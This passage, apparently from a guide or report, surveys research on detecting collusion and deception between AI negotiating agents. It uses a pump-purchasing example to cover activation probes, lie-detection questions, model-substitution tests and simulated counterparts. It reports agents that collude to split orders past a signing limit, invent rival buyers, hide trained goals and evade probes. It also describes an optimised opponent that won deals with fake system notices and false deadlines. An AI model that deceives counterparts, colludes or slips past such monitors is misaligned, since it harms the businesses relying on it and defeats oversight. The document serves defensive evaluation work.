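*Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) tries to get more information from text by combining several black-box tests. Mohsin and Rahman describe it as a sequential test, which accumulates evidence across runs. Because it uses text, it doesn't require the supplier's private data, but it does require repeated runs with the same group of agents. A manufacturer might have these if it orders pumps every month, but not if it places a single order. Neither Rose and colleagues nor Mohsin and Rahman report results for *Colosseum* or *Audit the Whisper* on their own episodes, so there is no direct comparison with the judges and classifiers.

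### What the record can settle

The poor results above mostly concern attempts to infer a secret arrangement from public behaviour. Transcripts and outcomes are much better evidence of whether an agent said or did a particular thing.

Broken promises are the easiest case. If the supplier's agent writes that the price includes shipping and then enters a quote that adds $1,800 for it, the manufacturer has both statements in its own records. It can compare every commitment in the messages with the quote, the contract and the delivery. It doesn't need to estimate the probability of collusion, and the supplier will find a mismatch hard to dispute. The manufacturer can reject the quote whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

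False claims are nearly as easy to catch if someone can check them. In the code-review runs of Rose and colleagues' transfer task, a colluding developer described a flawed change as a clean improvement, and an accomplice's review raised only cosmetic points. The honest reviewers almost always found the flaw anyway, because they could read the code. In a setting where agents wrote entries for a shared knowledge base, biased entries usually got through, because the honest curators concentrated on their own topics and skimmed the rest. The biased entries were public too, so the outcome depended on whether anyone examined them closely.

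A check also has to test the right claim. Storf and colleagues confirmed sabotage by testing the environment directly, for instance by running a monitoring function to see whether the agent had disabled it. Their labels therefore did not depend on a judge's opinion, but they knew which function to run because they had assigned the sabotage. The manufacturer can verify a certificate number or a competitor's listed price, but not the claim about the last 2,000 pumps.

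Agents sometimes state an improper deal openly, and then even crude methods can detect it. Mohsin and Rahman tested detectors on episodes released by Shi and colleagues, in which agents that review each other's work had started to collude without being told to. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents said what they were doing, while the activation probe did no better than guessing. But when Rose and colleagues set up the same kind of environment, agents put the collusion into words in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds. They had Claude Sonnet 5 look for it in the agents' written justifications and reflections, so part of the difference may come from where they looked.

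The manufacturer should therefore search its transcripts for open proposals, such as an offer to split an order. The search takes little effort and any proposal it finds is strong evidence, although the manufacturer can conclude little if it finds none.

Some harmful outcomes can be detected without reading any messages. Two $40,000 orders to the same supplier on the same day break the signature rule, and the manufacturer can find them in its order system and act on them before it knows how they came about.

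## Testing the counterpart by experiment

A transcript shows what the supplier's agent did once, in response to one set of messages. If the manufacturer can rerun the negotiation with something changed, it can find out what the agent's behaviour depends on. For this it needs the supplier to cooperate, for example by providing a test copy of the agent that starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. A supplier might agree to that more readily than to showing its prompt.

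### What to change between runs

In the simplest experiment, the manufacturer sends the same opening messages to the test copy 100 times without changing anything. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the replies will differ, and the manufacturer can measure how often a given behavior occurs. Suppose the agent says in some runs that 2,000 pumps are left and in others that 9,000 are, while its stock record stays the same. The manufacturer then knows, without seeing the warehouse, that some of those statements are false. It still doesn't know whether the agent misreported a figure it had or made one up. If the purchasing agent also writes its own replies, the conversations will diverge after the first exchange, so it helps to script the buyer's side.

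A more informative experiment varies one fact and holds everything else fixed. The supplier's agent should respond to some facts, such as the size of the order, but not to others, such as the purchasing agent's private maximum price. The manufacturer could already check whether past opening prices followed that maximum, but the cost of materials might have moved both. In an experiment, it can rule this out by setting the maximum at random for each run. If the opening price still follows the maximum, the maximum is leaking, possibly through the purchasing agent's own hints.

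The same method can test the claim about a rival buyer. In half of the runs, the manufacturer tells the agent that it needs the pumps by Friday, and in the other half that it has all month. If the agent mentions a rival buyer mostly in the Friday runs, the claim depends on the customer's urgency, which has no bearing on whether a rival exists. That is good evidence that the claim is unreliable, but not evidence of a plan to deceive, because a model that has learned the habits of sales talk could behave the same way without anyone asking it to.

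The manufacturer can also replace its own agent with a reference agent, meaning a buyer whose behaviour it already knows well, such as a simple scripted one. Or it can replace the supplier's agent with a stand-in that has true stock figures and an instruction to state nothing else. It learns most by doing both. Suppose it runs all four pairings and counts how often the pair splits the order to avoid the signature rule:

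| Buyer | With the supplier's agent | With the honest stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's purchasing agent | 12% | 1% |
| Reference agent | 2% | 1% |

Switching from the stand-in to the supplier's agent raises the rate of split orders by 11 percentage points with the purchasing agent, but by only one point with the reference agent. So neither agent produces many split orders alone, and about ten points come from the combination. Collusion would produce this result, but so would a purchasing agent that keeps mentioning the $50,000 limit to a supplier's agent that helpfully suggests a way round it. The manufacturer would have to read the transcripts to tell which happened.

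The honest stand-in will also differ from the supplier's agent in ways unrelated to honesty. If the manufacturer pays the stand-in $37 and the supplier's agent $40, the supplier's agent may just be better at bargaining. An honest stand-in that bargains hard makes a fairer comparison.

Finally, the manufacturer can interfere with the channel. It can put a relay between the agents that paraphrases each message, or that removes attachments and evens out delays. If the split orders stop when the relay paraphrases the messages, the exact wording probably mattered, as it would if the agents were using a code. Blocking a channel altogether shows whether the split orders depend on it, which is close to the stricter test of collusion that Rose and colleagues favoured.

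Rewriting can do other damage, though. It might blur a delivery term or a part number, and the agents might then fail to agree on anything. The manufacturer should therefore put honest pairs through the same relay and see how much their deals suffer. A code can also survive the relay if the agents put it in the content, for instance in whether a price ends in an odd or even number of cents. (Agents that exchange activations instead of text need different controls.)

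### How many runs it takes

These experiments often compare two small percentages, which takes more runs than people tend to expect. Suppose the supplier's agent breaks 5% of its commitments when it believes a human will read the conversation and 15% when it doesn't. The manufacturer wants a test with a 5% significance level, meaning that it would report a difference only 5% of the time if none existed. It also wants 80% power, meaning that it would detect this difference 80% of the time. The number of runs it needs in each condition is roughly

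n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The two products in the middle measure how much each rate varies by chance. A slightly more precise formula gives 141 runs per condition, so the manufacturer should plan for about 140, or 280 negotiations in total. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate would take about 430 runs per condition.

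With 20 runs per condition, the agent would break one commitment on average in one condition and three in the other. An exact test would need counts of something like zero and five to show a significant difference, and would detect the true difference less than one time in ten. Finding no significant difference after 20 runs is therefore very little evidence that the agent behaves the same way in both conditions.

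The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. If the manufacturer writes 14 scenarios and runs each ten times, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.1, the 140 runs in each group carry about as much information as 140 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 74, independent runs. The manufacturer can recover much of the lost information by using the same scenarios in both conditions and comparing results within each scenario.

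### Asking follow-up questions

An evaluator who suspects an agent of lying will learn little by asking it directly. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when they asked whether it had just told one. They proposed asking unrelated questions instead, on the theory that a model that has just lied will answer them differently.

They counted a false answer as a lie if the model gave the right answer under ordinary prompts. After a suspected lie, they asked 48 fixed yes/no questions. Some were about lying, some were simple factual questions, and some had no right answer, such as a request to choose randomly between yes and no. They reset the conversation after each question so that no answer could affect the next. A simple classifier then used the 48 answers to estimate the probability that the model had lied.

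They trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5 following instructions to lie, and it separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly on new topics. The closest test to the pump negotiation used 52 role-plays in which the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, and the AUROC was 0.76. When the classifier used only the questions that have no right answer, token probabilities raised the AUROC on the role-plays to 0.81, from 0.62 with plain yes/no answers, but the manufacturer can't see those probabilities.

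Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that the classifier's score closely followed the model's chance of lying again later in the conversation. The classifier can therefore miss an agent that lies once and then answers truthfully, as a competent dishonest seller arguably would.

Later results are worse. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report that the method had already performed close to chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark. They suspected that some of the models in such benchmarks weren't lying, because a model trained to repeat a falsehood may come to believe it. So they trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only training examples in which the model's private reasoning showed that belief.

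Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50. The unrelated questions had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models prompted to lie and 0.50 on models trained to hide something. An AUROC of 0.62 on the trained models suggests that a little signal was left, but not enough to be useful at the chosen threshold. This version of the method also had advantages that the manufacturer lacks, since it used token probabilities and a classifier trained separately for each model. The only detector that still performed well read the model's private reasoning, which the manufacturer can't do for the supplier's agent.

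Confident lies seem especially hard to catch from outside. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compared concealed answers with honest ones in one small model, Gemma 2 9B. A detector that used only the model's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.99 when the model was unsure of its false answer, but 0.68 when it was confident. Someone who reads only the text has even less information than this detector.

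I therefore don't expect the method to help the manufacturer much, and in a live negotiation the manufacturer couldn't reset the conversation between questions. Questions with checkable answers are more useful. The manufacturer could ask the agent for the serial numbers of the pumps it says are left, then compare them with what arrives.

### Checking that the model is still the same

All of these experiments assume that the test copy behaves like the agent that negotiates real orders. The supplier could run a different model in each, or change the model from one month to the next. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the same problem for people who pay to use models through an API, where a provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A dishonest provider can make this hard to detect by mixing replies from both models, or by recognising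 test questions and answering those with the advertised model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the returned text and the published weights of the model that the provider claims to use. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising it finds each reply:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

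The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the surprise of a reply is the sum over its tokens. If a reply has a total surprise of 150, and the expected total under the claimed model is 120 with a standard deviation of 9, then z = (150 − 120)/9, or about 3.3.

Honest providers use different settings, which make all replies somewhat more or less surprising. The test first adjusts for this shift by finding the randomness setting at which the scores balance around zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. The auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

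With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits on each of 26 honest services. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one setting, even with 400 requests, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model running on its developer's platform.

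The manufacturer could use this test only if the supplier claims to run an open-weight model. Even then, the supplier's long hidden prompt about pumps and prices would make its agent's replies differ from those of the same model without that prompt. None of the 26 honest services was known to add its own prompt, so the published false-alarm rate may not apply here.

A simpler check is to send the same questions every month and compare the answers with earlier ones. Clearly different answers would show that the model, prompt or settings had changed, but not which. The manufacturer would then know not to combine the old results with new ones.

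### Simulated counterparts

If the supplier doesn't offer a test copy of its agent, or the manufacturer hasn't chosen a supplier yet, the manufacturer has to test its purchasing agent against a simulated supplier agent. The results show how the purchasing agent behaves with that simulation, but they aren't direct evidence about the real supplier's agent.

A large advantage of simulation is that the evaluator knows the truth. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one model talk to another in tasks such as selling a house. They gave the speaker a list of true facts, and the listener had no reason to suspect deception. After each message, they estimated what the listener now believed and measured how far that was from the truth, which they call belief misalignment.

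Suppose the simulated supplier has 9,000 pumps, and its messages raise the buyer's belief that stock is running out from 20% to 90%. The buyer's error on that fact has grown from 0.2 to 0.9, even if no sentence was false. Abdulhai and colleagues found that this increase in error matched human judgments of deception better than the other measures they tried. Across eight models, they report deceptive behaviour in about 26% of turns when the prompt seemed harmless. A real purchasing agent might be less trusting than the listener in that study, so the manufacturer should measure its own agent's beliefs instead of relying on that rate.

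Petri, an open-source testing tool first released by Anthropic, automates much of the work of building simulations. A model called the auditor reads a plain-language description of a scenario, writes the prompts and invents the results of tool calls. Another model then scores the transcript. A recent extension lets the auditor run several agents at once and pass messages between them. The evaluator can decide which agents may talk to each other, and so can easily compare runs with and without a given channel. However, the auditor is a language model, so it could accidentally change a message while passing it on.

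*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes several practical problems that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea had with simulations of this kind. The institutes tested three agents on 12 office tasks, with another model playing the user. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user switched to acting as the assistant. In one such run, it offered to schedule the meeting it was supposed to request. Most of these conversations recovered after a few turns. A simulated supplier could likewise start helping the buyer, which would make the purchasing agent look like a better negotiator than it is.

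The simulated user also invented facts. When an agent said it couldn't find a flight reservation, the user supplied a made-up confirmation number and flight times. Giving the user more background and telling it to stay within that background mostly fixed this.

Agents rarely said they had noticed the simulation, and only in the flight-booking task. One of them couldn't open the booking site, decided it was in a demo, and made up a reservation. A purchasing agent that thinks the pumps are imaginary might accept a price it would otherwise refuse.

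Scoring caused fewer problems. The judge model agreed with human reviewers on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's runs and 390 of 408 in Korea's. The disagreements were mostly about interpretation. In one case, an agent never opened the files containing sensitive data. The judge counted this as safe handling, but the human reviewer said the run hadn't tested how the agent handled the data. In the pump case, a purchasing agent that ends every negotiation early would also never agree to a split order, so the manufacturer should count how many runs reached the point where it could have agreed to one.

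The scores depended heavily on who built the simulation, which is perhaps the most worrying result. Both institutes ran the same agent model on the six tasks that Singapore designed. It completed 35 of 60 runs correctly and safely in Singapore's simulation and 21 of 60 in Korea's. An evaluator should therefore run both sides of any comparison in the same simulation, and be wary of comparing its rates with other evaluators'.

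### An opponent improved on profit alone

A simulated supplier that behaves like a typical one won't show how much a determined one could extract. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the worst case by automatically improving an opponent against a fixed target agent. The opponent was GPT-5.2, and only its prompt changed. In each of five rounds, the search wrote three variants of each surviving prompt, played them against the target, and kept the four that earned the most. The messages weren't labelled as honest or deceptive, so any tactic could survive if it earned enough.

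They tested six target models in four games, with 20 episodes before the search and 20 after. In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 points, and each has a cost of 30. A deal therefore leaves 40 points of profit to share, while refusing gives both players zero. An opponent that earns more than 40 from a deal has persuaded the target to accept a loss.

| Target | Opponent's average profit before the search | After the search | Gain |
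|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | 44.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | 43.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | 36.35 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | 33.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | 21.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 18.85 |

Before the search, the players split the profit about equally. Afterwards, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 points out of 100 and lost 25 each time, when it could have refused and lost nothing. GPT-5.2's average of −13.10 makes it look safer than it was. Together with the opponent's average of 39.10, it implies that GPT-5.2 made a deal in about 13 of the 20 episodes and lost about 20 points per deal. Twenty episodes were enough to detect effects this large, although GPT-5.2's result is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval for the opponent's profit from about 25 to 53.

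The trading game is closer to the pump case. The opponent was buying an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 80 to the buyer. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent's average profit rose from 29.1 to 60.26, so it was paying about 20, half the seller's cost.

Wang and colleagues say that the opponent relied mainly on negotiating tactics, such as urgency and made-up constraints, rather than on attempts to override the target's instructions. This distinction looks less clear in their examples, because several of the tactics they list involve fake system notices, including one that the interface shows the two players' shares the wrong way round. A purchasing agent that treats everything in the supplier's messages as untrusted should resist those notices. False deadlines and rival offers are harder to filter out, because honest sellers have real ones.

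To use the losing transcripts for defence, the researchers gave each target its worst episodes, had it write a short list of rules for itself, and added those rules to its prompt. All six targets then made a profit against the same opponent in the bargaining game, from 1.55 points for MiniMax-M2.5 to 9.30 for GPT-5.2. An opponent that searches again can sometimes find a way past the new rules. Early results suggest that most of the improved targets held up, but a minority needed further rounds.

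The manufacturer could run this search without anything from the supplier, using the price its purchasing agent agrees to as the opponent's payoff. The highest price found would be a minimum estimate of what a determined seller could get, since a longer search might find a higher one. It wouldn't show that any actual supplier behaves this way.

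## Measuring the agent you control

The manufacturer needs the supplier's help to run experiments on the supplier's agent, but it can examine its own purchasing agent whenever it likes. The best place to start is the agent's prompt and written reasoning, because anyone can read them. A probe is worth building to detect what they may leave out, such as a goal the agent never writes down.

Fitting a published collusion probe to a single agent is fairly easy, but interpreting the score is harder. The published method combined several agents' scores before raising an alarm, and a high score may show only that an agent received an improper instruction.

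### Building the probe

The manufacturer first needs labelled examples, which can again come from rehearsals if its agent sometimes colludes in them. Rose and colleagues took theirs from the 36 committee runs in which two of the four agents colluded, which gave them 72 colluders and 72 honest agents.

They recorded each agent's activations at the last token of its public message, where they can reflect everything the model has read and written so far, including its system prompt. They used five neighbouring layers near the middle of the model (layers 26 to 30 of 64 in Qwen3-32B), and for committees they averaged the recordings over the three rounds. Mohsin and Rahman used layers 16, 18 and 20 of the 40 in Qwen3-14B and averaged the three scores.

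The choice of layer affects what the probe detects. Mohsin and Rahman found that layers 24 to 30 separated colluders from honest agents almost perfectly, but also flagged nearly every agent that deceived alone. They wanted to detect only collusion, so they used the earlier layers. The manufacturer might prefer the later ones, since it would want to know about both kinds of misconduct.

The next step puts every position in the list of activations on the same scale:

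z = (activation − training mean) / training standard deviation

Logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and a constant b that make the following probability high for colluders and low for honest agents:

P(colluder) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here w·z is the weighted sum of the rescaled activations. Dividing w by its length gives a direction d, and the score of a new message is s = z·d. (The weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8 in the earlier example already have length 1.) The last step is to choose a threshold from the scores of honest runs.

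Qwen3-32B produces 5,120 numbers per layer, and the probe had at most 144 examples to learn from. Logistic regression with that many weights could separate the examples perfectly even if their labels were random, so a perfect score on the training examples is no evidence that the probe works. Rose and colleagues tested each probe on a subject area left out of its training. They stopped the fitting after eight steps, before the weights had settled, because that gave the best accuracy on the areas left out. More flexible probes tended to do worse. On Qwen3-32B, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.81 on new kinds of task, while a small neural network had 0.56.

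### Results with every agent instrumented

The probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committees like those in its training data, with each of the four models that Rose and colleagues tested. On Llama-3.1-70B, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best recall was 1.00 on the blackjack games with hidden signals, compared with 0.38 on new kinds of task. All of these results used every agent's activations.

Neither recall figure applies to the purchasing agent, because the rules that produced them, Deception Split (0.38) and Activation Alignment (1.00), both compare agents. Of the rules tested, Peak Suspicion, which takes the highest score in the group, is the closest to what the manufacturer could do. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best rule for each model.

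| Model | New tasks, best rule | New tasks, Peak Suspicion | Hidden signals, best rule | Hidden signals, Peak Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

On the three larger models, giving up the comparisons lowers the average score only slightly, but scores vary widely between tasks. With Qwen3-32B, Peak Suspicion scored 1.00 on code review and 0.32, worse than guessing, on a software pipeline in which one agent writes code and another writes tests that avoid the code's flaw. These figures are rough because each task had at most six collusion runs. Peak Suspicion also still needs four sensors, because it takes the highest of four scores.

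### What one sensor can compute

| Rule | Calculation with every agent instrumented | Form with one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | Takes the highest score | The agent's own score |
| Likelihood-ratio scan | Adds the log-likelihood ratios of all agents that look more like colluders than honest agents | The agent's own ratio |
| Deception Split | Subtracts the average of the lower scores from the average of the higher ones | None |
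| Subset scan | Compares each possible group of suspects with everyone else | None |
| Asymmetry Probe | Classifies the run by the mean, variance and range of the scores, and by Deception Split | None |
| Sorted Concatenation | Joins all the agents' activations in order of score and classifies the result | None |
| Activation Alignment | Averages the similarity between pairs of agents | None |

The likelihood-ratio scan asks how much more probable an agent's score x would be if the agent were colluding. If honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and colluders' scores one with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, the logarithm of that ratio is

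ℓ = log(σ₀/σ₁) + (x − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) − (x − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²)

Suppose that honest scores average 0, colluders' scores average 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Then ℓ = 3(x − 1.5). A message that scores 3 has ℓ = 4.5, so it is about e^4.5, or 90, times as probable from a colluder as from an honest agent. Because ℓ rises steadily with x, a threshold on the ratio can raise the same alarms as a threshold on the score. The two could differ if colluders' scores were more spread out than honest ones, since a very low score might then also be evidence of collusion.

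Mohsin and Rahman's results suggest that these two rules are good choices even for an evaluator who has every sensor. With their best probe and a 1% false-alarm rate, the highest-score rule caught 86% of committee attempts, the likelihood-ratio scan caught 85%, and the subset scan, which compares agents, caught 76%.

The manufacturer does lose a baseline from the same conversation. If a tense topic raises all four agents' scores by 2, Deception Split doesn't change, because it subtracts one half of the group's scores from the other half's. But the same rise could push the purchasing agent's score over a fixed threshold and cause a false alarm. As a substitute baseline, the manufacturer could use matched controls, rerunning the same order with an honest stand-in as the supplier and subtracting the average score of those reruns. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the result of subtracting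 the average of ten reruns has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/10), or about 1.05, so the correction adds little noise. This is so far only an idea, and it would remove the effect of the topic but not of differences in how the stand-in writes.

### How often the sensor is on a colluder

A single sensor can be on the wrong agent. If k of n agents collude and the evaluator instruments m of them at random, the chance that at least one instrumented agent is a colluder is

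coverage = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m agents from n, and C(n − k, m) is the number of ways to choose only honest ones. With four agents and two colluders, one sensor covers at least one colluder in 1 − 2/4 = 1/2 of cases, two sensors in 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, and three in every case.

Coverage limits recall. If the alarm catches a share r of the cases it covers and has a false-alarm rate f, the overall recall with one sensor is

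recall = coverage × r + (1 − coverage) × f

If honest agents score the same whether or not others are colluding, a perfect probe on one of the four agents would have a recall of only about 0.5 at a 1% false alarm rate.

One advantage of using fewer sensors is that fewer honest agents can set off the alarm by chance, so the threshold can be lower. The next table shows the combined effect. As before, honest scores average 0 and colluders' scores average 3, with a standard deviation of 1. The table also assumes independent scores, the highest-score rule and 1% false alarms per conversation.

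| Setting | Sensors | Coverage | Threshold | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders among four agents | 1 | 1/2 | 2.33 | 0.38 |
| Two colluders among four agents | 2 | 5/6 | 2.57 | 0.59 |
| Two colluders among four agents | 3 | 1 | 2.71 | 0.73 |
| Two colluders among four agents | 4 | 1 | 2.81 | 0.82 |
| Two agents that collude with each other | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.75 |

The last row is the pump negotiation. Collusion needs at least two agents, so if only two are present, any collusion must include the purchasing agent, which the manufacturer's sensor monitors. In this example, that one sensor does nearly as well as four sensors in a committee.

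That advantage holds only for collusion between the two agents in the deal. If five suppliers' agents fix their bids, the purchasing agent is the victim, and its coverage is zero however large the group is. The formula doesn't apply because the manufacturer didn't choose its agent at random from the six. Coverage is also zero if the supplier's agent invents a rival buyer, because it is deceiving alone.

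Full coverage doesn't guarantee that the probe will detect collusion, either. Rose and colleagues tested uninstructed collusion with two agents per run, each reviewing the other's work. This is the closest of their settings to a two-party deal. Peak Suspicion had an AUROC of 0.49 there, no better than guessing. They say it is unclear whether those agents colluded deliberately or just reviewed badly, so there may have been no intention for the probe to detect, though the manufacturer would lose money in both cases.

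### The instruction and the decision

The purchasing agent may receive an improper proposal and turn it down. An alarm that goes off whenever a supplier suggests splitting an order would give the manufacturer very little information about its own agent, and would penalise the agent even when it refused.

Mohsin and Rahman test this with decliners. When they trained a probe the published way, on colluders and honest agents from the same runs, it couldn't tell colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46). It did only slightly better at telling colluders from honest agents who coordinated in private (0.60). On the committee task, the probe caught 6% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

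Rose and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of error. They kept the instruction out of the final message that every agent received before voting. They also trained a control probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents, and it scored near chance. But the instruction was still in the colluders' system prompts, which the model had processed before it produced the activations. The control probe couldn't have revealed this problem, because no honest agent had the instruction.

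AcMAS, a detector by Xu and colleagues that would also work on one agent, has the same weakness. It measures how far an agent's activations are from the average for normal messages. In Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction, it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of decliners. It also flagged 76% of honest coordinators, compared with 19% of agents with no extra instruction.

One possible fix is to include decliners among the honest examples when training the probe. The resulting probe, which caught 86% of attempts, separated colluders from decliners perfectly, but it could have done so just by detecting the extra sentence about refusing in the decliners' prompts. Deleting the instruction before scoring removed most of the separation. The probe also flagged 59% of the runs in which colluders received the instruction but never acted on it, compared with 90% of the runs in which they did act.

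The free choosers make a cleaner comparison because they all had the same prompt. Mohsin and Rahman trained what they call a decision probe on 674 agents that clearly joined and 560 that refused. On cases outside its training data, the probe separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98. Some of that separation may come from the agents' own words, because a joiner had usually agreed in the private channel before it wrote the public message that the probe scored. The manufacturer could find such an agreement without a probe by reading its own agent's messages.

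The decision probe was still a poor alarm, catching 19% of committee attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Adding other kinds of honest agents to its training data raised this to 30%, and adding agents who had freely chosen whether to coordinate for an honest reason raised it to 45%. Mohsin and Rahman describe these improved versions as exploratory. More examples of joiners hardly helped. In one version, increasing them from 160 to 674 raised recall from 10% to 14%.

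The probe's worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, and Mohsin and Rahman concluded that it had learned to detect private agreement more than hidden intent. This is a serious problem for a purchasing agent, whose job is to reach agreements. The manufacturer should therefore train its probe on rehearsals in which the agent gets the same improper offer and sometimes accepts it, along with many ordinary deals that ended in agreement. The published results don't show how well such a probe would work.

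To get some idea of what the probe that caught 86% of attempts detects, Mohsin and Rahman edited the model's activations along the probe's direction. When they erased this direction while colluders wrote their messages, collusion succeeded in 26% of runs instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction left the rate at 43%. Adding the probe's direction to decliners didn't make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text. So the model uses this direction when it colludes, but adding it isn't enough to make an agent collude. Their interpretation, which they say they didn't test, is that the direction represents having a collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused.

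A probe that mainly detects instructions is of limited use when the manufacturer can read the agent's prompt. Even a classifier that counted words in the agents' prompts and private messages caught 49% of committee attempts, and a careful human reader would presumably do better. The probe is more useful when the agent's goal doesn't appear in the text.

### Goals trained into the weights

The manufacturer might pay a contractor to fine-tune its model, or download a version that a stranger has modified. Such a model could favour a particular supplier even if its prompt contains no instruction to do so.

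Mohsin and Rahman tested whether probes can find this kind of goal. They deleted the instruction from the contexts of colluders who had acted, then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on those agents' replies. They trained a second adapter the same way on honest coordinators' replies. Then they ran ten committee cases that were not in either adapter's training data, giving every agent the same honest prompt. In a pilot, agents with the colluders' adapter voted for the worse option 96% of the time, while agents with the honest adapter or no adapter never did.

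Both probes were trained only on agents with instructions. The one trained on instructed colluders still distinguished agents with one adapter from agents with the other at an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe did so at 0.928. Two methods that used only the agents' public messages reached 0.76 and 0.81. On the 474 messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the worse option, the probes reached 0.991 and 0.891.

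A stricter test also left out everything after the first private argument for that option. On the remaining 133 messages, the first probe still scored 0.970, but the decision probe fell to 0.67, with an interval reaching down to 0.50.

The results were much worse at a fixed threshold. The first probe flagged every run with the colluders' adapter, but also 21% of runs with the honest adapter and 28% of runs with no adapter. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs it should have caught. The manufacturer would need a new threshold. It could set one from honest runs of the original model if it knows which model the contractor started from.

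It is also unclear what the probes detected. The colluders' replies may have left a trace of their style in the weights, which the honest adapter doesn't control for. The trained goal was also unusual, because without the instruction there was no motive for the agents to learn. They instead learned something closer to sabotage, working with partners to push for whatever the evidence didn't support. Mohsin and Rahman cite a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues, in which probes trained on more general examples did little better than guessing at detecting a behaviour trained into a model. They also cite a 2026 paper by Haralambiev, which found that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can evade probes.

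### Probes on a single agent

Results are much stronger for one agent working alone. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They used 163,016 training transcripts from 28 sources, mostly existing datasets to which they had added a question, such as whether the assistant had answered accurately. Their most flexible probe was a small neural network that combined activations from six layers and many tokens.

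They also tested agents on a normal task and, in some runs, told them to complete a secret side task as well. After each tool call, they inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They calculated the probe's score with "Yes" filled in as the agent's answer and again with "No", and used the difference. This cancels out anything about the conversation that raises both scores, so it gives a single agent some of the protection that Deception Split gets from comparing agents. The manufacturer runs the purchasing agent's model, so it could do the same and ask whether the agent had broken a purchasing rule.

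On 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a set of such tests, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read the agent's actions. The gap is small, and the monitors couldn't see the agent's private reasoning, which the manufacturer can. The probes' main advantage may be cost, since Hollinsworth and colleagues say the monitors were orders of magnitude more expensive to run.

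This test reduces the instruction problem but doesn't eliminate it. Steps the agent took before starting the side task counted as honest, even though it already had the instruction, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have raised false alarms on them. But steps from entirely honest runs also counted as honest, and a single AUROC doesn't show how well the probe handled each kind of honest step.

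Another test used two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal. One had been trained to have the goal and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. Without the written reasoning, no reader could have told the denials apart, but a probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective on models trained to hide something, but Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes work well in that setting.

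These probes detect only statements that the agent believes are false. If the purchasing agent thinks that splitting an order is allowed, it can honestly deny having broken a rule, and the probe should find nothing. The probes are also not designed to detect a misleading message made up of true statements.

### Testing one seat in a group

No published study seems to report how many cases of collusion a probe catches when it reads the activations of only one agent in a colluding pair or group. Rose and colleagues cite a similar study from 2025, in which Golechha and Garriga-Alonso applied single-agent detectors in a multi-agent game of deception.

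Mohsin and Rahman's comparisons of colluders with decliners, and of joiners with refusers, also come close because they rank agents individually. But those AUROCs don't show what an alarm on one agent would catch at a strict threshold. The recall of 0.86 comes from taking the highest score in a group, where each extra colluder is another chance to cross the threshold. Mohsin and Rahman found a lone colluder the hardest to detect. With only one sensor, the manufacturer would lose those extra chances but could set a lower threshold.

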